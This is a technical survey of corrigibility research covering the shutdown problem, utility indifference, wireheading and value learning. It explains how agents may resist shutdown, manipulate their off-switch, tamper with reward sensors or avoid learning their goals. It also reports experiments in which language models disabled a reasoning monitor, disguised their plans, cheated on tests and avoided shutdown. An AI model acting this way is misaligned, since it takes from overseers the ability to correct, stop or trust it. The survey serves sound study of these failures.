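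The correction depends only on the first action, so it does not affect which second action is best. An agent that sees a press still maximises U_S and shuts down. Before any press, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that no press will come. The design meets the first requirement and, on a generous reading, the fifth, but acting as if no press will come causes two failures.

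The agent has no incentive to make its successors obey shutdown commands. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machinery respond to the button would lower U_N by 0.001, and U_S is −1,000 if the programmers press the button and the machinery keeps running. Without the shutdown code, f rises to 1,010, so the agent gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 if the button is pressed. With the code, it gets 9.999. The agent therefore leaves the code out, and it would do so however small the gain in U_N and however bad the result of a press.

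The other failure is that the agent may arrange for the button to be pressed when there is bad news. Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] would be 10, and f would make the case with a press worth 10 as well. The agent prefers 10 to 5, so it builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

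This is harmless with a coin, but the same reasoning would lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange for a press whenever it lost. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button. It would also have a reason to interfere with programmers who tended to press the button after very good news under U_N.

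Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, since the agent goes wrong by treating the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. They thought the successor problem was harder, because compensating the agent for a press is central to the technique. They say Armstrong's own version avoids the successor problem but still makes the agent act on false beliefs. The fourth and fifth requirements are also in tension. An agent that maximised U_N would leave out the shutdown code, so somebody has to decide how much U_N the agent should give up to keep its successors obedient. Letting it give up as much as necessary is not safe, because it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

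### The simplest case of value learning

Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls the general task the switch problem. An agent has to change from one utility function to another when somebody flips a switch. It should want to keep the switch working even if it can rewrite its own code, and it should not try to influence whether anyone flips the switch. The programmers have already written both functions, so the agent needs only a single observation to learn which one applies.

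A machine that learns the walker's tastes from her complaints has the same structure, but with many more possible utility functions and many more observations to learn from. If it can edit itself, it too should preserve its ability to learn, and it should not stop her from complaining. An agent that hides the button and a machine that silences its owner are both controlling the evidence that determines their goal.

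The switch problem isolates this difficulty better than real value learning does, because the agent still has a reason to interfere even though the data are one unambiguous bit and it does not have to generalise from them. Researchers would still need to work out how to infer human values after solving the switch problem, but until they can solve it, they do not know how to build an agent that will let them correct what it has inferred.

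Arbital describes several other attempts. One gives the two functions fixed weights, such as 0.75 and 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press, so that the agent gains nothing by changing that chance. But suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every case where the button is not pressed, and the agent gives those cases a weight of 0.75. It behaves as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25 per cent, the same mistake as with the coin.

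Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that fixes the weights at the correct probabilities. The agent assumes a fixed chance of a press and looks for an action that is best under that assumption and also produces that chance. In the asteroid example, there may be no such action. If the agent starts from a 10 per cent chance of a press, pressing only after an impact looks best, but this makes the chance 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, pressing only after a miss looks best, but this makes the chance 1 per cent, so pressing only after an impact looks best again. In the version they proposed, the agent ignores whatever causes the press when it evaluates an action. Arbital's discussion suggests that such an agent might treat the real world as nearly impossible, because it can no longer see real correlations between the button and other events.

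Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had more success with a restricted version of the problem, showing that some reinforcement learners do not learn to avoid interruptions. Q-learning, for example, values each situation by the best action the agent could take next, so forcing the agent to do something else does not lower the value it assigns to the situation. This works because the agent has no concept of being interrupted, and it also cannot modify itself. The same reasoning would not apply to an agent that understands what an off-switch does.

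A commenter on the Arbital article thought that indifference dealt only with symptoms. If the reason to study corrigibility is that an agent should have something like intellectual humility, making it indifferent to having its shutdown button pressed does not give it that humility. The commenter also expected the switch problem to become easy once researchers knew how to build an agent that handles moral uncertainty well or adopts its users' preferences about shutdown. Researchers cannot use the model to test either idea, because its agent has two complete utility functions and therefore no uncertainty about what to value.

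### Thornley's theorems without a utility function

Thornley (2024) shows in *The Shutdown Problem* that the difficulty does not depend on the method of combining U_N and U_S. He assumes only that the agent has preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over possible courses of events. These preferences may have gaps, where the agent neither prefers either of two lotteries nor regards them as equally good, so there may be no utility function that represents them.

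In his model the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. His first theorem says that it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what happens with one. This holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
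- Its preferences are transitive, so that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the lottery it prefers.
- It does not mind moving probability between lotteries it regards as equally good.
- It predicts its own choices at least one step ahead.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has manipulated the button.

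An agent could escape the first theorem if it had no preference about the button, but by the second theorem, agents that discriminate well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one. By the third theorem, patient agents will give up utility now to control whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up. Suppose an agent gets 1 unit of utility a day, starting tomorrow, until somebody shuts it down. It values each day at a fraction γ of the day before, so staying on for ever is worth γ/(1 − γ). Lowering the chance of a press tomorrow from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 0.4 times that, which is 0.4 if γ is 0.5, 3.6 if γ is 0.9 and 39.6 if γ is 0.99. An agent has to be patient to carry out long projects, but that patience also makes it willing to give up more to stay on.

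These theorems apply to any agent whose preferences meet the conditions, even if the agent learned those preferences and nobody wrote down a utility function. Thornley uses the conditions to guide the search for a solution, since a safe agent must break at least one of them. The last is the most tempting to break, because developers could train an agent to dislike manipulating its button, but Thornley doubts that they could ever be confident the dislike was strong enough and covered every form of manipulation.

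Other formulations do use a utility function. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) counts a shutdown problem as solved if the expected utility for the human is not negative, so its definition of success requires a human utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which human and machine share a payoff that only the human knows. It focuses on a single utility function because that is the usual assumption in work on shutdown.

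### Nayebi's five weighted utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with an impossibility result for agents that maximise a single stream of rewards, discounted over time. The result covers environments where shutting down gives zero reward for ever, another action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and the reward function gives positive scores to some states that people consider catastrophic. An agent that expects positive reward from continuing will not shut down. It will tamper with its rewards whenever it can, and it will enter a catastrophic state if enough reward follows. Nayebi concludes that no such reward function meets all five of Soares's requirements in every environment of this kind.

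Much of this follows from the assumptions. For instance, shutdown always gives the agent zero utility, so the programmers cannot compensate it for being shut down in the way Armstrong proposed.

Nayebi's alternative uses five utilities. In the one-round version, an assistant can act immediately, which disables the off-switch. It can also propose the action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The weights below are one set that satisfies Nayebi's conditions, assuming any impact penalty is at least 0.5.

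| Utility | How the assistant scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 10 |
| Access to the switch | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 if any is false | 6 |
| Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing how well the world serves a set of other goals | 5 |
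| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

If the assistant waits, its lowest possible score is 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, which it gets if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. If it acts without approval, its highest possible score is −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. The assistant therefore always waits, whatever the task offers. Nayebi uses similar comparisons to show that the assistant never lies and always chooses the message with the least impact.

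The design still adds its five utilities into one number. It avoids the impossibility result because of what those utilities measure and how they are weighted, and because the one-round game has no action for tampering with rewards.

Nayebi also proves a version for learned utilities. With the weights above, the chance of a safety failure is at most 3.2 times the sum of the planning error and four times the error in the learned utility. If planning is perfect and the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01, the bound is about 13 per cent. Such a limit on the error is a strong condition because it must hold for every possible history, whereas tests on a sample of data can only measure typical errors.

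Patience causes trouble in the version with many rounds, as it does for Thornley's agents. The proof requires the penalty for an unsafe action to outweigh anything the agent could gain later. If the agent values the next round at least half as much as the present one, a larger weight on deference cannot achieve this, and Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards instead. For the low-impact utility, the limit on patience is a third or less.

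A rule that every new agent inherits the same five utilities meets Soares's requirement about successors. Nayebi proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent that somebody has tampered with will ever misbehave, because such a method would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. But checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

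The task utility replaces U_N, and the four safety utilities replace U_S. Nayebi says the design does not depend on an "ill-defined human utility oracle", and the safety utilities look easier to specify than everything people value. But somebody still has to supply all five utilities or train accurate versions of them. The truthfulness score, for example, compares the assistant's messages with the actual state of the world. Obedience also does not guarantee a good result. If the task would do 2 units of harm and shutting down would do 1, an obedient assistant will still carry out the task for a careless overseer who approves everything.

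### Hudson's transformation of a given goal

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with a reward function that may be wrong and changes it so that the agent accepts corrections. The agent first gets a free way to refuse any shutdown or change of goal, which removes its reason to spend effort on preventing requests. For each action, it then predicts the long-run reward it would earn under the original goal if it took that action and refused all requests. Its new goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction, plus a small bonus δ for accepting requests:

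R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses

s is the situation, a is the action, i is the choice to accept or refuse, and Q is the predicted long-run reward. The agent considers only the immediate value of R_C, so it has no incentive to keep its goal for the future. All its long-term planning goes into predicting Q.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. One square on the direct route sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour to the button subtracts 1, the square triggers a request half the time, and δ is 0.1.

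| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target under both goals, but it refuses to shut down under the original goal and accepts a shutdown request under the transformed one.

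The transformation also removes the agent's reason to build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. An agent that could refuse to shut down would gain nothing from the arm, so it predicts 5 minus whatever building it uses up. The prediction depends on what would happen if a press had no effect, which is close to the counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues hoped would help.

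Hudson proves that this works for any "basic" goal, one that does not value having a particular goal for its own sake. An example is making diamond, as opposed to remaining a diamond maximizer. The agent performs as well as before until the first request arrives, provided that the results of its actions do not depend on which goal it has. However, it has no definite reason to avoid an action that blocks requests without lowering its utility, and it may also block them by accident. For successors, Hudson assumes a known list of actions that create agents without the right goals and penalises everything on it. Writing that list is much of the difficulty of the fourth requirement.

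So the original reward function is still given, but it no longer has to be right. The designers also have to specify which channels count as legitimate for sending corrections. In a complicated environment nobody can calculate Q, so Hudson proposes training a second part of the network, called a critic, to estimate it. The agent would then choose the action the critic rated highest, which is the arrangement Turner and Baker warned about.

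Hudson tested the idea in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent should disable shutdown requests from an unauthorised source and accept them from an authorised one. The transformed goal usually produced this behaviour, while the standard methods almost never did. In the second, the agent should accept a change of goal without trying to cause one. A large reward for accepting changes worked about as well there as the transformation.

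In a further experiment, three language models attempted programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt also told them that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. When it gave them the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still tried to cheat about nine times in ten, as the theory predicts, because the transformation doesn't change the underlying goal. The experiment shows only that the models can follow a description of the transformed goal. Hudson has yet to test training a language model on the transformed reward.

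### Thorstad's change to the problem

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether the problem as usually stated matters for catastrophic risk. He changes Thornley's statement of the problem in three ways. The agent has to accept shutdown only when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. People can request shutdown in any way they like, instead of having to press a button. The agent may also encourage people to shut it down, since this could be good if it is about to cause a disaster.

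Thorstad thinks Thornley's first theorem does not show that this version of the problem is difficult, because the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. A request is evidence that something terrible may happen if the agent continues. An agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to ignore a request, so it would not meet Thornley's last condition, which requires it to regard obeying and resisting as equally good in themselves.

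This argument assumes that the agent's goal already includes some concern for people. Soares and colleagues wanted a method that would work even if U_N was badly wrong, and a pure diamond maximizer would not care that continuing was bad for humans. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could rule out his solution by assuming an agent with little concern for people, but says they would have to defend that assumption. He thinks it is not enough to show that perfect alignment is difficult, because an imperfectly aligned agent might still care enough to stop before a catastrophe.

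Thorstad makes a related objection to work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar on agents that learn their reward function. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function under which the right actions are best in the training situations. Suppose that under one of these functions, shutdown is the best choice in a new situation. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to, the new function fits the training equally well, but staying on is now the best choice if the agent is patient enough. There may be many such states, so functions that make shutdown the best choice can be a small minority. Thorstad replies that training does affect what systems do in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either.

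The experimental evidence Thorstad reviews is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. This supports his claim that clear requests make a difference, but the tasks were trivial and the models had no strong goal that shutting down would defeat.

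He also argues that some solutions sacrifice too much performance. Thornley and others have trained agents to have no preference between courses of events of different lengths, so that they have no reason to delay shutdown. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent collects coins for two time steps but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins. The trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, then collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. If the short game offers one coin and the long one offers a hundred, it gets 50.5 on average instead of 100. This is a loss if the agent would use the extra time well. But an agent can get the additional coins only by postponing its own shutdown, which the training was meant to discourage.

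## Wireheading in agents that are given, or must learn, a utility function

An agent that works for a reward has an incentive to take over the reward signal, much as the agents in the shutdown problem had an incentive to take over their button. Theorists call this wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Theorists have studied it in agents that pursue a reward, agents that start with a utility function and agents that have to learn one. Using nearly the same mathematics for all three makes it easier to see how much of the problem comes from having to learn the utility function.

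### Why AIXI would seize its reward signal

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, takes an action at each step and then receives an observation, part of which is a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every program that could be its environment, discards those that are inconsistent with what it has observed, and gives each of the rest a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits. A 100-bit program gets eight times the weight of a 103-bit one, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It uses the weighted programs to calculate the total reward it can expect after each possible action, up to some horizon, if it continues to choose well. It then takes the action with the highest total. Hutter proved that AIXI maximises expected reward in this sense and that no computer could run it.

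AIXI's programmers only have to send a reward when they get what they want, without having to describe what that is. This arrangement is weak because the reward reaches AIXI as part of its observations, and a capable agent may be able to change what it observes.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this by adding a "delusion box" to the environment. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to alter it. A reward-seeking agent can therefore set its reward to 1 for ever. Suppose it believes with probability P that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists and it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest,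 when:

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be 67 per cent sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 91 per cent sure if it earns 0.9. Higher rewards for honest work only delay the switch, because the agent can become as sure as it needs to by exploring. Ring and Orseau call these steps arguments rather than proofs. A later demonstration program, *AIXIjs* (2017), includes a small grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶.

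Replacing the reward with a goal does not necessarily prevent wireheading. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal. This agent uses the box too, because it can program the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Of the four kinds of agent they compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it gains most from observations it could not predict, and it can predict whatever it has programmed the box to show.

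They then let the environment change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best behaviour for a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The box guarantees full reward, so the agent can lose reward only if a change to its code stops it from using the box.

### Hibbard's utility function over a learned model

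*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed that an agent could avoid the delusion box by learning a model of its environment and calculating utility from that model. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight as he writes, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs and judges how they are from his mental model of the house, so he has no wish to fool himself about them.

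The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, taking both fit and simplicity into account. This program has internal states that the agent may not observe. The agent works out the probability of each possible sequence z of these states and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and is then set at random. The agent sees the bit through a sensor, which it can override with any value. It scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the current bit. If it leaves the sensor alone, it can predict the bit on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average score is 0.875. If it overrides the sensor, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5. An agent scored on matching the sensor reading could override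 the sensor and get 1 every time. Hibbard's agent gains nothing by doing this, because its utility function refers to the bit in its model of the environment.

The utility function has to depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, because otherwise the agent could not account for having blinded itself. The agent also has an incentive to keep observing only if the environment is partly unpredictable. If it had a perfect model of a deterministic environment, it would no longer need to observe and would have no reason to protect its sensor. Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown that his method works in two examples but has not proved that it works for a broad class of agents.

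He proves that such an agent will not rewrite its own utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only for a definite gain. The proof holds for any utility function, including a bad one.

Whether anyone can define a model-based utility function depends on what the designers know in advance:

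- If they know the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the model and the utility function together.
- If they know something about it, as with the physical world, they can write specifications for the agent to match against the model it learns.
- If they know nothing about it, they cannot define such a function.

A specification might be a description, an image or a recording. For the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent would have to find John Smith and his health in its model. This is the ontology identification problem, and Hibbard assumes that the agent has an algorithm for it. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case something later does. He argues that using rewards does not avoid the need for prior knowledge, because relying on them already assumes that the environment accurately indicates what the agent should do.

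An inaccurate model would also cause trouble. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argues that the resulting failures would be much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), describes a less obvious problem. Errors in the model cause errors in the utility function, so the agent should update both as it learns, but it might calculate that it could score better on its current function by removing the updates. Even an agent that is given its goal therefore needs to be willing to let its understanding of that goal change.

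### Dewey's agent with many possible utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already compared reward-seeking agents with agents that learn a utility function. He argued that an agent like AIXI would change its environment to get rewards whether or not it did what its designers wanted. He proposed replacing the reward with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how likely each one is, given everything the agent has done and observed. The value of an action a is then:

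V(a) = Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

The first sum runs over complete histories h that might follow the action, and the second over the utility functions U in the pool. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains this with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. The correct utility function depends on where the person is, so the drone should change its goal when it finds out.

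The formula scores each history using the probabilities the agent would have at the end of it. This lets the drone value information it does not have yet, but the drone's own actions also influence which history occurs. If home is closer and the drone treats a text message as proof of where the person is, it could score well by sending itself a message saying the person is at home. Whether it would do so depends on the rule P(U | h), which somebody has to design. A good rule would give no weight to messages the drone had sent itself.

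### Armstrong's agent that avoids asking

Armstrong showed that an agent can steer what it learns without forging evidence. In his example, an agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmers which function is correct.

Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its current values, which give each utility function a weight of one half. If it asks, it will bake a cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time, which it values at 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 1. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore chooses not to ask.

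The agent avoids this version of the problem if it uses the values it would have after hearing the answer. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But if it has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, because it will have to bake a single cake, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore does not ask, and causes three deaths. If its options were instead to make three cakes or cause one death, it would make an effort to get somebody to say "cake".

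The agent goes wrong because it knows which answer it would hear but has not changed its values to match. Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a, the probability that the agent expects to give u later must equal the probability it gives u now:

E[P(u) after a] = P(u)

An agent that meets this condition can still learn. If it thinks two answers are equally likely, it may expect its probability for cakes to move from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. If it already knows that the answer will be "cake", it must give cakes a probability of 1 before it asks, so it gains nothing by not asking.

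The condition must also hold when the agent takes any particular fact as given. Suppose the agent will be able to make three of one thing but only one of the other, and doesn't know yet which is easier. It expects that if it asks, a reliable source will say that the harder one is right. Asking would give it an expected utility of 1 instead of 1.5, so it avoids the question. The simple condition doesn't rule this out, because the agent's overall probability that making cakes is right stays at 0.5 whether it asks or not.

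Armstrong did not know how to design an agent that satisfied the full condition, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful. He offered a cruder alternative that extends utility indifference to any change of goal the programmers make. But an agent built this way would sacrifice anything it would later value for a tiny gain according to its current goal.

### Reward as evidence about the true utility function

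*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares reward-seeking agents, agents with a known utility function and value learners in a single model. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state s of the world. A person looks at the state and sends a reward equal to its true utility, u*(s). The agent receives this reward through a sensor, which its action may have altered. In the running example, the agent plays chess and a judge sends 1 if it wins, −1 if it loses and 0 otherwise. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, it sees 1 whatever the judge sends.

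The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, is about what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of seeing reward r there, allowing for any tampering. The second, C, is about values. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the total probability of all the functions that give state s a utility of r. The three agents calculate the value of an action as follows:

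Reward agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) · r

Utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

Value learner: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) · u(s)

C(u | s, r) is the probability that the value learner gives to u after seeing reward r in state s.

The reward agent fixes its sensor at 1, but the utility agent does not, because the reward is not part of its formula. Everitt and Hutter compare the two to people deciding whether to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which provides pleasant delusions. Only the reward agent would enter. But somebody has to write the utility agent's u in terms of the agent's own representation of the world, which is the difficulty Millidge raised.

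The value learner is supposed to care about the world without anyone having to write u. However, when it sees reward r in state s, it rejects every utility function that does not give s a utility of exactly r. The remaining functions all give s a utility of r, so their average is also r. If we replace this average with r in the value learner's formula, we get the reward agent's formula. The two agents therefore make the same choices, and the value learner also wireheads.

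In one example, the agent can either lose the game or reach a neutral position. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the true utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another, under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both.

| Action | Value to the learner | Chance of seeing a reward of 1, from B | Chance that the state is worth 1, from C |
|---|---|---|---|
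| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The learner chooses to lose with its sensor fixed at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is possible only if losing is good, so the learner ends up certain that it was meant to lose. It has made the less likely goal look true because that goal is easier to satisfy.

### The consistency constraint

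Everitt and Hutter avoid this by restricting the actions the learner can choose. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to, each reward has the same probability under B as under C. In the last row of the table, a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B but 1/3 under C, so the learner cannot take that action. It can take the other two, and it prefers the neutral position to an honest loss.

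The main theorem is that a learner restricted in this way has no incentive to wirehead. For any allowed action, B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel out when we average over the rewards the agent might see:

Σ B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u)

The agent expects its later probability for u to equal its current one, as in Armstrong's condition. The value of an allowed action then becomes:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) · u(s)

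The reward no longer appears, so the learner ranks its actions by the states they lead to. It can still learn from the reward it actually sees. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing the milk should change a person's belief about it but deciding to look should not. Tampering with the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

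The constraint uses only the agent's own probabilities, so the designers do not need a list of actions that count as tampering or a way to find the sensor in the agent's model. They do need B and C to agree in every state where the sensor is accurate, and the agent must have at least one allowed action. Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately changes it. The agent needs this assumption to hold in order to learn the right utility function, because the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to tamper, and accidents or other people could still change the sensor.

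Making B and C agree is the hardest part. One approach is to find a few states where the sensor is certain to be accurate, then solve for the probabilities C(u) that would produce the rewards B predicts there. Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy world with twenty states, seven possible rewards and ten utility functions. Each state had a sensor that was accurate, reversed, fixed at −3 or fixed at 3. Two well-chosen states with accurate sensors were enough to recover C. The reward agent always fixed its sensor at 3. The restricted learner chose only allowed actions, which under most settings led only to states with accurate sensors. But Everitt and Hutter built B from a known set of probabilities over the same ten functions and an exact description of each sensor, so a matching C was certain to exist. They doubt that designers could usually describe the sensors this precisely.

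The constraint does not rule out all tampering. A sensor fixed at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, because both utility functions predict a reward of 0 there anyway. Everitt and Hutter say it also passes after a loss, but this does not fit their definition, since C assigns probability 0 to a reward of 0 in that case. Their theorem does not depend on the example.

Another problem is that some of the utility functions the agent considers may favour tampering. For example, one might set the value of a state equal to whatever the sensor reads. This function is consistent with every possible reward, so no evidence from the sensor could count against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might start with too little probability to matter, or that designers could use only functions that mostly ignore the sensor.

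The theorem also covers only one action and one reward, which is a serious limit for a theory of learning because the agent has no later decisions in which to use what it has learned. An agent that maximised the final formula over many steps with fixed probabilities C(u) would never learn. If its designers updated C after each reward, the agent would expect its later versions to have different goals, and would try to avoid learning for the same reason as Armstrong's first agent. Everitt and Hutter designed their learner to avoid this problem by judging outcomes with its future probabilities, but they leave the proof for many steps to later work.

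Other kinds of value learning have the same weakness. An agent that learns from people's actions or advice could alter what it sees so that the evidence supports an easier goal. Everitt and Hutter expect that a similar constraint would work for these agents, but they have not proved it.

### Giving AIXI other utility functions

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) return to agents with a given utility function and ask which functions AIXI could pursue. They replace the sum of rewards with a function that assigns a utility to each history of actions and observations. They do this partly because an agent that maximises rewards might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators choose, so the creators may want to specify the goal themselves.

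Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop making predictions after a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of what happens next may therefore add up to less than 1. The missing probability can represent either the chance that the agent dies or the agent's ignorance of what will happen. AIXI's designers could usually ignore the difference, but designers who use a general utility function have to decide how much utility to assign to an unfinished history.

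Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent could assume the worst continuation, which here is a reward of 1 at every remaining step because rewards are never lower than 1. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3. The agent's choice therefore depends on how its designers interpret the missing probability, even though they have specified every reward. When the lowest possible reward is 0, assuming the worst gives the same values as assuming death, which explains why the interpretation rarely mattered for AIXI.

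Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best course of action exists for any continuous utility function, meaning one that gives nearly the same utility to histories that agree for long enough. Without this condition, there may be no best choice. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. It can always get more by waiting another step, but it gets nothing if it never presses the button. They also show that the pessimistic agent's values are sometimes easier to approximate than those of an agent that treats missing probability as death. They do not think this justifies pessimism, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

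A utility function over histories does not by itself prevent wireheading. Alex Mennen, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected in 2012 to an earlier proposal of this kind because such a function still depends only on what the agent can see. Hibbard's example suggests that such a function can still avoid wireheading, since the history also records when the agent overrode its sensor, and the function can take that into account. But the function has to include a way to infer the state of the world from the history, and the existence of a best policy for AIXI does not show its designers how to write that part.

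## The off-switch game, where only the human knows the utility function

In Everitt and Hutter's model, the person who knows the true utility function only sends rewards. In an assistance game, she is a second player who can choose her behaviour so that the machine learns what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition, and its title was the original name for these games.

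A human and a robot act in the same world. At the start, chance picks a parameter θ, which fixes the human's utility function for the whole game. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, but both know the prior, P₀, which gives the probability of each possible θ. At each step t the world is in some state s, and each player chooses an action, aᴴ or aᴿ. Both players try to maximise the same expected total, with later steps discounted by γ:

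E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)]

Researchers call R a reward function, but here it measures the human's true utility. The robot never observes the value of R, so there is no reward signal for it to seize. The robot also shares the human's payoff without copying her desires. If it sees her reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to make her coffee but not want coffee itself.

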